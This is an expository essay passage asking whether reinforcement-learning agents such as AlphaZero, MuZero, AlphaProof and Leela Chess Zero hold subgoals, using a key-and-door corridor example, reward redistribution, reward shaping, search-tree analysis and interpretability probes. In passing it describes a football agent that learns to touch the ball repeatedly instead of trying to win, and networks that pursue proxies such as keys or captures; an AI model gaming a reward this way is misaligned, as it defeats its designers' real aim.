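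He calls AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems, the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a geometry program had together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal standard. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) published the full method in *Nature* as *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*. Others have since built similar provers, including *Aristotle* (2025), which also combines Monte Carlo tree search with a learned value function.

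AlphaProof's search has explicit subgoals. It writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and its moves are commands called tactics. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a tactic can split the goal "prove A and B" into two independent subgoals, "prove A" and "prove B". AlphaProof's designers added a special kind of node to the search tree for this case, where the program decides which subgoal to tackle first.

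*NanoProof* (2026), an open program that closely follows AlphaProof's search, even rewards such splitting, because its reward is minus the depth of the finished proof tree. If one step splits a theorem into two parts that take three steps each, the tree has a depth of four, although the proof contains seven steps.

The program itself generates these subgoals for each theorem as it runs, as the General Problem Solver did. Mathematics suits this method unusually well because proving A does not undo a proof of B, which makes the subgoals serializable in Korf's sense. But in chess, if a player wins a pawn and then turns to the safety of her king, her opponent may use the time to win the pawn back.

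## Does a value function contain subgoals?

When AlphaProof splits a theorem into two parts, we can read both subgoals in its search tree. AlphaZero's value output for a chess position is a single number, so if its values contain subgoals, they must lie in how that number changes from one position to another. We can't list AlphaZero's values for every chess position, but the corridor with the key and the door has only eleven reachable states, so we can work out its whole value function and check whether getting the key shows up in it as a subgoal.

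### Walking away from the reward

Bellman's rule defines the value of a state as the reward for its best action plus γ times the value of the state that action leads to. The only reward in the corridor is 1, for entering cell 6, so with γ = 0.9 a state n steps from the end has a value of 0.9^(n−1). An agent in cell x with the key is 6 − x steps from the end, so the value of that state is 0.9^(5−x). Without the key, the agent needs x steps to reach cell 0 and then six more to reach cell 6, so the value is 0.9^(x+5).

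| | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the key | – | 0.531 | 0.478 | 0.430 | 0.387 | – |
| With the key | 0.590 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1.000 |

The agent starts in cell 2 without the key. Stepping left takes it to a state worth 0.531, so that action is worth 0.9 × 0.531, or 0.478. Stepping right is worth 0.9 × 0.430, or 0.387. A greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest value, therefore walks away from the reward and fetches the key, although nobody has written "get the key" anywhere. An agent that minimised its distance from cell 6 would walk right as far as the locked door and stay there. (A robot planner that scores its plans by their distance from a picture of the goal runs the same risk.)

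The values depend on the discount, γ, as Murphy shows by computing them for a similar row of cells. With γ = 1, both directions have the same value, because the agent can always turn round later and still get the full reward. With γ = 0, only the last step has any value. With γ between 0 and 1, the agent prefers shorter routes, and the shortest route in the corridor starts with the key.

The value function does not single out getting the key as a subgoal. The value at the start, 0.478, equals 0.9² times 0.590, the value on picking up the key. This can be read as a two-part plan in which the agent spends two steps getting the key and then collects whatever the key is worth. But 0.478 is also 0.9 times the value in cell 1, and 0.9⁴ times the value of being back in cell 2 with the key. Bellman's rule splits off one step at a time, so we can cut the best route at any state and get an equation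 of the same form. Dietterich's MAXQ does divide its values at meaningful subtasks, but it cannot learn where the divisions should go.

Along the best route the values are 0.478, 0.531, 0.590, 0.656, 0.729, 0.810, 0.900 and 1.000. Each is about 1.11 times the one before, including the third, where the agent picks up the key. An eight-step corridor with no key or door would produce the same values, so the values alone are not enough to tell which corridor they came from.

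The values rise to the left until the agent has the key, and to the right afterwards. But the agent with two rules also changes direction at the key, without aiming for anything.

The difference between the two rows of the table measures how much it would help the agent to be handed the key. The difference is 0.25 in cell 2 and rises to 0.51 in cell 4, because an agent at the locked door has furthest to walk back. But an agent that already has the key would also be helped, by 0.17, if it were carried from cell 2 to cell 4, and few people would call cell 4 a subgoal. A difference in value shows that something is useful, which is only part of what makes it a subgoal.

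### When the key stands out

The values rise so evenly because the agent is perfect. Suppose instead that it is half-trained and now has to pick up the key with a separate action. It always walks to cell 0, but it picks up the key in only one episode out of five. Once it has the key, it always gets the reward. In the other episodes it wanders off and gets nothing.

Without discounting, the value of a state is this agent's chance of success from there. It is 0.2 all the way to cell 0, then jumps to 1.0 if the agent picks up the key or drops to 0 if it leaves without the key. These changes make the key easy to find in the value function.

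*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) uses such jumps to help programs learn from delayed rewards. It moves the reward from the end of an episode to the moments when the expected result changes. In our example, the agent receives 0.2 at the start, 0.8 for picking up the key, and nothing more on reaching cell 6. In a failed episode it receives 0.2 at the start and −0.2 for leaving without the key. The totals are still 1 and 0, and *RUDDER* proves that redistributing rewards leaves the best policies unchanged if every episode keeps the same total.

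They also prove what the ideal redistribution is. Let q(s, a) be the expected final result after taking action a in state s and then following the agent's policy. The expected reward for the action at time t should be:

q(sₜ, aₜ) − q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

With these rewards, the expected sum of all later rewards is always zero, so the program can judge an action by averaging the rewards that immediately follow it, without waiting for each episode to end.

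A program that is still learning can only estimate q, so RUDDER trains an LSTM, a network with a memory, to predict the final result at every step of a completed episode. It uses the change in the prediction from one step to the next as the reward. An ordinary network would make a fresh prediction from each state, and its random errors would create rewards even at steps where nothing important happened. The LSTM can keep its prediction unchanged through those steps.

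In one test, the agent had to defuse a bomb that would go off at the end of the episode, but it got small immediate rewards for running away. RUDDER learned to defuse the bomb faster than the methods it was compared with, including a version of Monte Carlo tree search, and its advantage grew as the delay got longer. On 52 Atari games, adding RUDDER to a standard algorithm called PPO made learning faster in 32 games and slower in 20, and the gains were clearest in games with long delays. In Bowling, RUDDER moved the reward from the end of the episode to the actions that steered the ball. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that the method may also introduce spurious rewards.

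Even with perfect predictions, a jump in value is an unreliable sign of a subgoal, because it marks where the result of an episode is decided. As our half-trained agent improves, it picks up the key more often, and the jump shrinks. When the agent succeeds in half of its episodes, the jump is 0.5. When it always succeeds, there is no jump, although it still needs the key as much as ever. Luck can also produce jumps. A chess player's chances rise sharply when her opponent blunders, whether or not she planned to bring it about.

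Redistributing a reward does not depend on subgoals either. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one of several successors to *RUDDER*, which shares the final reward equally among all the steps of an episode.

### Subgoals from ten recordings

*Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2020) goes further and turns the redistributed rewards into explicit subgoals. It starts from the claim that the action values of an optimal policy resemble a step function, rising whenever the agent completes a subtask. This cannot be true of an optimal agent in an environment without randomness or discounting, because its chance of success is 1 throughout. But the claim is reasonable for the agents that need help, since they sometimes fail.

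Their method replaces the LSTM, which needs many examples, with a technique that biologists use to compare proteins. It converts each recording of a successful player into a sequence of events, then lines up the sequences so that events common to all of them share a column. An event in a new episode earns reward when it improves the episode's match with this shared pattern.

Patil and colleagues could check the results in a small task with a key and a chest because they knew which events mattered. They counted an event as detected if it received more than the average redistributed reward. With two to ten training episodes, the alignment method detected 96% of the key events on average, and the LSTM detected 46%.

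They then applied the method to the video game Minecraft, where a player who wants a diamond must first gather wood and stone and make a series of tools. The program received a reward only for the diamond. It aligned the ten shortest successful recordings of human players, marked as a subgoal every point where the redistributed reward exceeded a threshold, and trained a separate sub-agent for each of the 31 stretches in between. The whole system obtained a diamond in 0.1% of its attempts. For comparison, 31 sub-agents that each succeeded half the time would obtain a diamond in about one of every two billion attempts.

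So a program can find useful subgoals that nobody has labelled, but it found these in recordings of people who already knew they needed tools. The method also relies on all the players following the same strategy, and it had to extract the subgoals with a threshold and give them to sub-agents. The result is better evidence that subgoals help a struggling learner than that ordinary value functions contain them.

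### Paying for progress

RUDDER replaces the original reward. Designers more often keep it and add a bonus for progress, called a shaped reward, but a careless bonus can change what the agent learns to do. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent rewarded for touching the ball may learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win.

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to avoid this. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is then:

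F = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose Φ is 0.5 while the agent has the key and the episode is still running, and 0 otherwise. In the corridor, the agent gets a bonus of 0.45 for picking up the key, then loses 0.05 on each of its next five steps and 0.5 on entering cell 6. After discounting, these amounts add up to zero. The potentials at intermediate states always cancel, so the total bonus depends only on where the agent starts. The bonuses can make a good policy easier to learn without changing how policies rank.

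Eric Wiewiora proved in 2003 that, for a learner that stores a separate value for each state, this kind of shaping is equivalent to using Φ as the initial value estimate. A designer can therefore put the same hint about the key in either the rewards or the initial value function. In that sense, a value function can contain a hand-specified subgoal.

The best potential of all is the optimal value function itself, V*. The shaped reward for an action then becomes:

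R(s, a) + γ V*(s′) − V*(s)

By Bellman's rule, the first two terms add up to V*(s) for the best action and to less for any worse one. The best action therefore earns exactly 0, and every worse action earns a negative amount. In cell 2 without the key, stepping left earns 0.478 − 0.478, or 0, and stepping right earns 0.387 − 0.478, or −0.091. An agent that looked only one step ahead and cared about nothing but its next reward would solve the whole task. (Where chance affects the next state, the same is true on average.)

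This shaped reward is the advantage of the action under the optimal policy. It removes the long horizon completely, yet picking up the key earns 0, like every other step on the best route. The agent still reaches the key because every action off that route earns a negative reward.

A designer who knew V* would have solved the task already, which was also Korf's objection to one-step subgoals. In practice Φ is a guess, and a poor guess may not speed up learning. Arjona-Medina and colleagues add that the original reward still arrives late under this kind of shaping. In a test designed to show the problem, their method, RUDDER, learned much faster than three versions of shaping.

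### One value for every pair of states

So far each value has described progress towards one fixed goal. Some programs learn a goal-conditioned value function, which takes the goal as a second input and can therefore also estimate how far it is from the start to the key, or from the key to the door. In a world without chance, the best such function amounts to a table of distances. If d(s, g) is the smallest number of steps from state s to goal g, then:

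d(s, g) = min over w of [ d(s, w) + d(w, g) ]

Here w can be any state, and the best choice of w is one that lies on a shortest route. A detour through any other state makes the journey longer, which is the triangle inequality familiar from geometry. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, write the same relation in terms of values, as V(s, g) ≥ V(s, w) × V(w, g). (They define the value as γ to the power of the distance, which is one factor of 0.9 lower than in the corridor table.)

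Park and colleagues call w a subgoal, but the formula does not pick out the states that people would choose. We can split the corridor's eight steps into two to the key and six to the end, but also into one and seven at cell 1, or five and three at cell 3 with the key. Only states off the route fail the test. Going through cell 3 without the key, for instance, takes one step plus nine, or ten in total.

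*Sub-Goal Trees* (Jurgenson, Avner and colleagues, 2020) uses the relation to plan a route from the middle outwards. It first chooses the state w that best divides the journey into two halves, then divides each half in the same way until every step is filled in. In the corridor, it would first choose "in cell 2 with the key", which differs from the start only in having the key. Its next two waypoints would be picking up the key and standing at the door with it.

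That resembles a plan a person might make, but only because of where these states happen to fall along the route. The method divides routes by length, regardless of where the keys or doors are. If the agent started in cell 1, the first three waypoints could be cells 1, 3 and 5, all with the key, and picking up the key would appear only when the program filled in the remaining steps.

Even so, arbitrary waypoints are useful when the values contain errors, because a program that follows such values one step at a time can drift further from the best route with every choice. Jurgenson and colleagues prove that, over N steps, the extra length of a route built from waypoints grows at most in proportion to N log N, whereas the extra length of a route built step by step can grow with N². The proof covers only deterministic systems.

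*Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) proves that the optimal costs of travelling between states always form a quasimetric, and that every quasimetric gives the optimal costs for some task. Being a quasimetric is therefore the only structure that optimal costs are guaranteed to have in every task. A quasimetric is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality but may differ in the two directions. For example, the agent needs four steps to get from cell 2 without the key to cell 2 with it, but has no way back if it cannot put the key down.

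The value function for a single goal has no such structure. Wang and colleagues point out that any assignment of numbers to states is the optimal value function of some task. The values of tasks with subgoals need not share a pattern that the values of other tasks lack.

Their own learning method builds the triangle inequality into the network, so it holds for every w. Training fixes the length of single steps and pushes all other states as far apart as it can. They compare this to pulling on two objects joined by several chains, where the shortest chain limits how far apart the objects can get. The method learns the length of the shortest route without choosing a waypoint.

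### Subgoals that exist only during training

Transitive RL chooses waypoints only during training. It estimates the value of a long path by multiplying the values of two shorter paths that meet at a waypoint. In the best case, each round of updates doubles the distance over which the values are correct, so a path of a thousand steps needs about ten rounds. The simple learner in the first section passed information about a reward back one state at a time.

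Taking the best w among all states works badly with a neural network, because the maximum tends to pick out a state whose value the network overestimates. Park and colleagues therefore choose w at random from the states between s and g in a recorded journey. When they drew w from the whole dataset instead, performance fell substantially.

The tests used three long simulated tasks. In one, a humanoid robot must walk through a giant maze, and in the other two, a robot arm must solve puzzles by pressing buttons. The table compares the method's success rates with those of two other methods, one that learns from one step at a time and one that learns directly from the lengths of the recorded journeys.

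| Task | Transitive RL | One step at a time | Whole journeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant maze | 79% | 3% | 79% |
| Button puzzle, 4 × 5 | 97% | 19% | 47% |
| Button puzzle, 4 × 6 | 51% | 13% | 37% |

A version of ordinary learning that looks several steps ahead did about as well as Transitive RL, but only after Park and colleagues tuned the number of steps for each task. So dividing journeys at waypoints mainly made good performance easier to get.

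The trained agent is flat, since its policy receives only the current state and the final goal. Intermediate states helped to calculate its values, but the agent does not select them as targets when it acts. Its success shows that subgoals can help an agent learn even if it does not use them afterwards.

Transitive RL can overestimate values when the outcomes of actions are random. *GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury et al., 2026) describes a teleporter that sends the agent to one of two places with equal probability. The goal is one step away from the first and ten steps away from the second. With γ = 0.99, the true value of entering the teleporter is 0.938. Transitive RL's update gives 0.980 because it treats the closer destination as if the agent could choose it, and more data does not correct the error.

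The triangle inequality still holds here. The mistake is in the value of the single random step, which Chowdhury and colleagues correct by averaging over the places it may lead. On nineteen simulated tasks, their version had the highest average success rate of the methods they compared. Their example also suggests that an agent can use a state as a subgoal only to the extent that its actions make reaching that state likely.

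### What AlphaZero's number leaves out

A complete table of distances between states contains enough information to identify having the key as a subgoal. In a world without chance, the pairs of states that are one step apart form a map of the task. If we delete every state in which the agent picks up the key, no route to the goal remains, so having the key is a landmark. But this method requires the distances between all pairs of states and a further calculation, and chess has too many positions for anyone to draw the map.

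Suppose AlphaZero's value for a position rises from 0.1 to 0.4 after a player castles. Castling may have made the king safer, given the rook a better square, or exploited a mistake in the opponent's last move. The value combines all such factors into one number, which is enough to compare moves but does not show which condition, if any, the program is trying to bring about.

We also don't need to find a subgoal in the values to explain flexible behaviour. Suppose the state in the corridor includes whether the door is open, and the agent knows the correct value of every state. With the door open, stepping left from the start is worth 0.590 and stepping right is worth 0.729, so the agent ignores the key and goes straight to cell 6. It would also find its way round a crate in the wider room. It therefore passes both tests in the second section using only a table of numbers and a rule for choosing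 the largest.

Real programs have to estimate such numbers for states they have never seen, and two networks may do this differently. One might base its estimate on whether the door is locked and how far away the key is, while another might have learned only to give higher values to states with keys. If the door was always locked during training, both could give the same values there. With the door open, the first network would head for cell 6, but the second might still go for the key, much like the maze-playing network that collected keys it could not use. Researchers could not tell the two apart by their values in training, so they would have to test the networks in new situations or examine how they compute their values.

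## Does a search tree contain subgoals?

The values in AlphaZero's network do not show why one position is better than another. But the program also builds a search tree, which anyone can print and read after a move. Many positions in the tree lie between the current one and the end of the game, and the program chooses its move because of where they lead, which sounds a lot like having subgoals.

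### Positions that might arise

Each node in the tree stands for a position that might arise, whereas a subgoal is a condition that the agent tries to bring about. The example of the corridor with the key and the door shows how much the two can differ.

Suppose an agent searches the corridor with a network that gives every state a value of 0 and both moves the same probability. Every average in the tree stays at 0 until a simulation reaches cell 6, and only one of the 256 possible sequences of eight moves gets there. Once a simulation finds that sequence, backup raises the average value of every move in it, including the first step to the left. The tree now has a node for picking up the key, but the program treats it exactly like the node for walking back through cell 3.

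With a correct value function, the same agent needs to look only one step ahead. Its tree then contains only cells 1 and 3, and it still steps left. So whether the key appears in the tree depends on how much search the agent needs in addition to its network, and is weak evidence about whether the agent is trying to get the key.

The General Problem Solver would work backwards from the locked door and make getting the key a subgoal before it had found a route to the key. Monte Carlo tree search works only forward from the current state. It reaches the key along the way, but it doesn't mark the key as a target or limit the search to routes that lead to it.

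### The main line as a plan

There is a good argument that a search tree does contain subgoals. After a search, the most visited moves form a main line, made up of the program's preferred move, the best reply it has found, its own next move, and so on. In the corridor, the agent's main line is to get the key, walk to the door and go through. The first step to the left has a high value only because of what comes later. If we replaced everything after the key in the tree with a value of 0, the agent would have no reason to go left. The program has therefore selected the intermediate states on the main line for their consequences, so they come close to meeting the definition of a subgoal.

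A search also passes both behavioural tests from the second section if it predicts the effects of its moves correctly. If a crate blocks the way to the key, moves into the crate make no progress, so the search shifts its visits to a route around it. If the door is already open, the direct route has a higher value, and the main line no longer includes the key.

An agent can have a subgoal and later abandon it, so the fact that the program runs a new search at every move and can abandon its main line each time doesn't rule out subgoals. A traveller walking to a bus stop may stop heading there when a neighbour offers her a lift, but the bus stop was a subgoal until then. The second test even requires an agent to give up a state that has stopped being useful.

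A better objection is that the main line includes too much. Like the value function, it does not distinguish getting the key from being in cell 3. And in chess, every second position on it results from the opponent's move. Suppose the main line has the program taking a knight, the opponent recapturing, and the program then giving check. The program is not trying to bring about the recapture, and would be better off if the opponent overlooked it. An observer can pick out the positions the program is working towards, so the main line is good evidence of functionally implied subgoals. The program uses all the positions to choose a move, but it does not encode any of them as something to achieve.

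### How much the tree does

Even if we count the main line as a plan, it may be a short one. In *OptionZero*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured the search trees of a baseline version of MuZero, which ran 50 simulations per move, in 26 Atari games. The trees were 14.5 actions deep on average. Each action lasts four frames, and the games run at 60 frames a second, so the search reached about one second ahead in games that can last half an hour. Anything the program did to achieve a more distant result had to come from the network.

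Longer searches helped MuZero only a little in Atari games but much more in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that in Atari, the trained MuZero improved slightly with more simulations, levelled off at around 100, and then got slightly worse. It also played well with a single simulation, which means following the policy without any search. In Ms. Pac-Man, it learned to play effectively with only six simulations per move during training, too few to try all eight possible actions once. However, they tested it with 50, and agents trained with more simulations did much better. In Go, MuZero trained with searches of about a tenth of a second and kept getting stronger with searches of up to ten seconds.

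In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues separated three ways that search can help MuZero. It can provide better moves for the policy to imitate, choose the agent's moves during training, and choose its moves in the final test. They switched these uses on and off in eight tasks and scored the agents on a scale where an untrained agent gets 0 and the full MuZero gets 100. An agent that never looked more than one step ahead had a median score of 46.7. Using search only to provide moves to imitate raised this to 68.5, and using it only to choose moves during training raised it to 66.7. With both, the median was 90.3, even though the agent did not search during the test.

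The median hides large differences between tasks. The table compares the full MuZero with the agent that searched only during training.

| Task | Search in the test | No search in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 Go, games won | 72% | 40% |
| Sokoban, puzzles solved | 97% | 85% |
| Acrobot, score | 620 | 203 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, score | 45,347 | 41,960 |
| Hero, score | 29,917 | 29,970 |

The opponent in Go was Pachi, a program that plays like a strong amateur. In Acrobot, the agent must swing a double pendulum upright and balance it. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Sokoban seems to need subgoals as much as any task here, yet the trained network solved most of the puzzles without searching a tree.

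The trees used in training did not need to be deep either. When Hamrick and colleagues limited the depth to two moves, the policies still performed reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go, although deeper trees improved performance in both. A tree two moves deep cannot contain a position ten moves away. If an agent trained with such trees still prepares for distant positions, it must have learned to do so from the network's value estimates.

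### When the agent leaves its habits

Hamrick and colleagues also tried choosing moves by MuZero's learned values, using a search that ignored the policy and tried every move in turn. Sokoban has five possible moves, so after five simulations this search had tried each once and could take the one with the highest value. It did far worse than following the policy. They suggest that the values contain large errors for moves the policy rarely makes, and that a search that tries every move encounters those errors.

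MuZero's learned model has the same weakness. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained agents to balance a pole, land a simulated spacecraft and play the Atari game Breakout, then compared the model's predicted rewards with those from the real environment. The predictions were very accurate over short stretches, but less accurate over longer ones and for sequences of actions that the agent was unlikely to choose.

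He and colleagues tested whether the model could support a search for new behaviour by replacing the policy's suggestions with equal probabilities for all actions, and the value estimates with random play inside the model. This search worked to some extent in the pole task but failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. When they restored the policy's suggestions, search did better than the policy alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but not in Breakout. They conclude that the policy also keeps the search in areas where the model is reliable.

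This seriously limits an agent that has to find its own subgoals, because a useful intermediate state often lies off its usual path. Suppose MuZero has trained in the corridor only with the door locked. If we then open the door, its model may still predict that it can't get through without the key, and the search will then lead it to fetch the key. AlphaZero would go straight through, because it gets the effects of its moves from the rules.

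The three environments are simple, and the learned model did much better in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that it worked as well as AlphaZero's exact rules, even in searches a hundred times longer than those in training. But the policy guided those searches too, so they do not show how well the model would predict the results of moves to which the policy gives very low probability.

### Can the network replace the search?

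MuZero's policy learns to imitate its search, so some people regard the network as a compressed copy that could eventually replace the search. This is nearly true already in Atari, where Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy has internalised the benefits of searching. It is clearly false of the agents that Hamrick and colleagues trained on 9 × 9 Go, which won little more than half as many games when tested without search as with it.

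In full-size Go, longer searches remained beneficial throughout training. This can happen even if the network is learning from the search, because a better network also improves the search. The network alone can eventually play as well as an earlier version did with search and still be weaker than the current version with search.

A perfect copy of a search's moves may still lose part of the search itself. If we search the corridor from every state and record the best move each time, we get the agent with two rules. Its rules reproduce the search's moves exactly only as long as the door stays locked. A large network might instead learn to do some lookahead itself.

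### Can enough search correct a mistaken goal?

During training, AlphaZero's network may come to value something that usually goes along with winning, such as capturing pieces, much as the maze-playing network kept collecting keys it could not use. Some people argue that the search overrides such preferences. If a capture leads to defeat, enough simulations would reveal this and the program would choose another move.

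With unlimited simulations, this would be correct for AlphaZero, because its search would reach every possible ending, where it uses the real result instead of the network's estimate. Go players have noticed that when programs of this kind are ahead, they give up territory to make the win safer, as one would expect if they maximized only their chance of winning. However, the network also trains on wins and losses, so it may have learned this preference independently of the tree.

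With 800 simulations, a chess program usually reaches few of a game's possible endings. Suppose its network overvalues by 0.2 any position in which the program is a queen ahead. If taking the queen allows checkmate in two moves, the search will probably find the mate and count the loss against the capture. If the capture loses slowly over forty moves, the tree will contain only the network's estimates. Each estimate is 0.2 too high as long as the program remains a queen ahead, so averaging them does not remove the error. Further training might remove it, because the program would lose such games and train on the results.

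The argument is weaker still for MuZero, which uses the network's values even for finished games. Unlimited search would find the best play according to its model, even where the model is wrong. Even a perfect model is not enough with a realistic amount of search. Hamrick and colleagues gave agents the real simulator for a small version of Ms. Pac-Man and tested them in unfamiliar mazes. More search helped at first, but scores were falling by 3,125 simulations. They attribute the decline to errors in the learned values and policy.

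### Searches that do set subgoals

AlphaProof's tree is different because some of its nodes are things the program has to achieve. When it splits a theorem into parts, it has to prove all of them. A chess program also has to prepare for several possible replies, but its opponent will play only one, so the program never needs to reach the positions that follow the others. Like the General Problem Solver, AlphaProof works backwards from the theorem to statements that would be enough to prove it.

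Other programs search directly over target states. Subgoal Search, described by Huang and colleagues, proposes a state several steps ahead and uses a separate low-level policy to find the actions that reach it. HIPS learns its subgoals from expert demonstrations. In these trees a node on the chosen path is a subgoal, because the program selects the state first and then tries to reach it. The drawback is that the program has to check whether it can reach that state. A later version of HIPS adds a search over single actions to guarantee that it can.

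Huang and colleagues' program, OptionZero, adds options to MuZero's tree without specifying any target state. Its options are fixed sequences of actions, which makes them more like Korf's macro-operators than the skills Sutton and his colleagues proposed. For each state, the network predicts the longest sequence that the agent would follow with a probability above one half. If the agent would choose each next action with a probability of 0.8, the sequence has three actions, because 0.8³ is 0.512 and 0.8⁴ is about 0.41. The search can then follow the whole sequence in one step or take a single action. If the search selects the sequence, the agent carries it out without searching again until it ends.

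The program learns the options from its own play. With options of up to three actions, the mean score on the 26 Atari games rose from 923% to 1,054% of the human level, and scores improved on 20 of the games. With options of up to six actions, the mean was 1,026%.

About three quarters of the options repeated one action. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, the most common option was to keep moving up. A few were more elaborate. In Hero, the agent used four options in a row to drop to the ground, plant a bomb beside a wall, retreat from the blast, and go through the gap while firing. The options specify only the actions, though an observer would naturally call the gap in the wall a subgoal.

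The tree's average depth grew from 14.5 actions to 20.7 with the shorter options and 24.9 with the longer ones. The higher scores are therefore better evidence that looking further ahead helps than that having subgoals helps.

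## What have researchers found inside trained networks?

In several of the games that Hamrick and colleagues tested, MuZero's network played nearly as well without a search tree as with one. If a network playing without search prepares for distant results, it must do so in its activations, the numbers it computes between receiving a position and choosing a move. Researchers can read these numbers, usually with probes, to find out what information they contain. Researchers can also change the numbers and see whether the network chooses a different move, which is better evidence of whether it uses the information.

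### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that human players use. They defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position. For example, one rule gives 1 if the player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Other concepts came from Stockfish's handwritten scores for features such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move), and the team added 116 more, including forks and pins.

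For each concept, the researchers trained probes to predict its value from a weighted sum of the activations in one layer of AlphaZero's network. Each of the 20 layers has 16,384 activations, so they penalised probes for using too many of them. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on positions outside the training set.

A chess position contains everything needed to work out whether the king is safe, so a probe trained on the network's activations might calculate this itself. To check, McGrath and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw board. They could predict many concepts more accurately from the activations than from the board, so the network had done at least some of the calculation.

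"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" tested for human chess concepts in the network throughout training. Many concepts appeared at about the same early stage, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing fast. A second training run followed much the same course. Among the concepts, material, meaning the worth of the pieces on each side, was the best predictor of the network's value output early in training. King safety and mobility became important only relatively late.

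AlphaZero's single value doesn't show why it rises after a player castles, but this gives us some reason to think that king safety contributes. Still, a network can encode whether the king is safe without encoding a safe king as something to bring about, just as the corridor agent registers whether it has the key. McGrath and colleagues also point out that their probes measure only correlation, so the network might encode a concept without using it.

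Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and human players lack. They expected AlphaZero's plans to include "context-specific instrumental goals", such as capturing a particular piece in an advantageous position. This was an assumption they made in designing their method, not a discovery of subgoals in AlphaZero.

Schut and colleagues used both AlphaZero's network and its search tree to find patterns of activation that go with a sequence of moves. They kept a pattern only if they could teach it to another program and if it contained information missing from human games. They showed four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated these patterns. In one, most players would continue their attack by capturing with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen to c1 and begins regrouping its pieces on the other side of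 the board. After studying AlphaZero's moves, the grandmasters found its choices in such positions more often than before.

The study had only four players, but their improvement suggests that the patterns correspond to something people can learn. A grandmaster who has learned this idea may well adopt "regroup on the queenside" as a subgoal, but that doesn't show that AlphaZero had the same subgoal.

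### A future move inside Leela

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied its policy network with the search switched off. This network had learned to imitate the search results of an earlier version. Without search, it still plays very well, with a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

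Leela's network is a transformer, the design behind most language models. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine or alter what it stores about a single square.

In one of the chess puzzles that Jenner and colleagues gave the Leela network, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The network outputs only a first move, and the researchers wanted to know whether it had also computed the rook move. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version did not, since these were the most likely to require looking ahead.

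Their main technique was activation patching. They first ran the network on a puzzle, then ran it on a slightly altered position, such as one with a piece removed, where the original move was no longer best. Finally, they reran the original puzzle but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If the network then assigned a lower probability to the right move, the original activations had contained information it needed.

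The square where White's second move would land was unusually important. Replacing its activations in the tenth layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to lowering its probability from 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues found an average reduction of 0.55 for the most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle, leaving out the altered square and the one where the first move lands.

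They also found a route by which this information could reach the first move. Leela's transformer has 360 components called attention heads, which carry information between squares. One head often carried information from the square of White's second move to the square of the first. The team blocked this connection by setting one number to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this was enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less.

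A probe could also identify the square of White's second move in 92% of the puzzles, compared with 15% when the network had random weights. Accuracy may be lower in ordinary positions, because these were all puzzles that Leela solved and that had a single best line. Still, together with the patching, the result is good evidence that the network sometimes chooses a move because of what it will be able to play later.

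Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether the network compares different lines, which Jenner and colleagues had not done. The test used 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves about the same probability. Disrupting the activations for a later move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as we would expect if it compares the two by where they lead.

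Cruz also probed for more distant moves, and accuracy fell with distance. Probes for the player's fourth move did poorly, though still better than probes of a random network. The mechanism varied with the type of position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had identified mattered most when the opponent immediately captured the piece that had just moved, especially if checkmate followed. Cruz could not determine whether the network was planning or using sophisticated pattern matching, such as recognising certain sacrifices together with the moves that usually follow them.

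### Routes in Sokoban

More direct evidence of planning comes from networks that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network with no search tree and no separate world model. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move. It keeps activations for each square of the board and carries them over from one move to the next.

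Researchers probed a box-pushing agent's network for two concepts, each giving every square one of five labels: up, down, left, right or never. The first records whether the agent will step onto the square again and, if so, from which direction. The second records whether the agent will push a box off the square and, if so, which way. Both depend on the agent's future moves, so the correct labels can't be known until the episode ends. Probes given the network's activations predicted the labels far better than probes given only the board.

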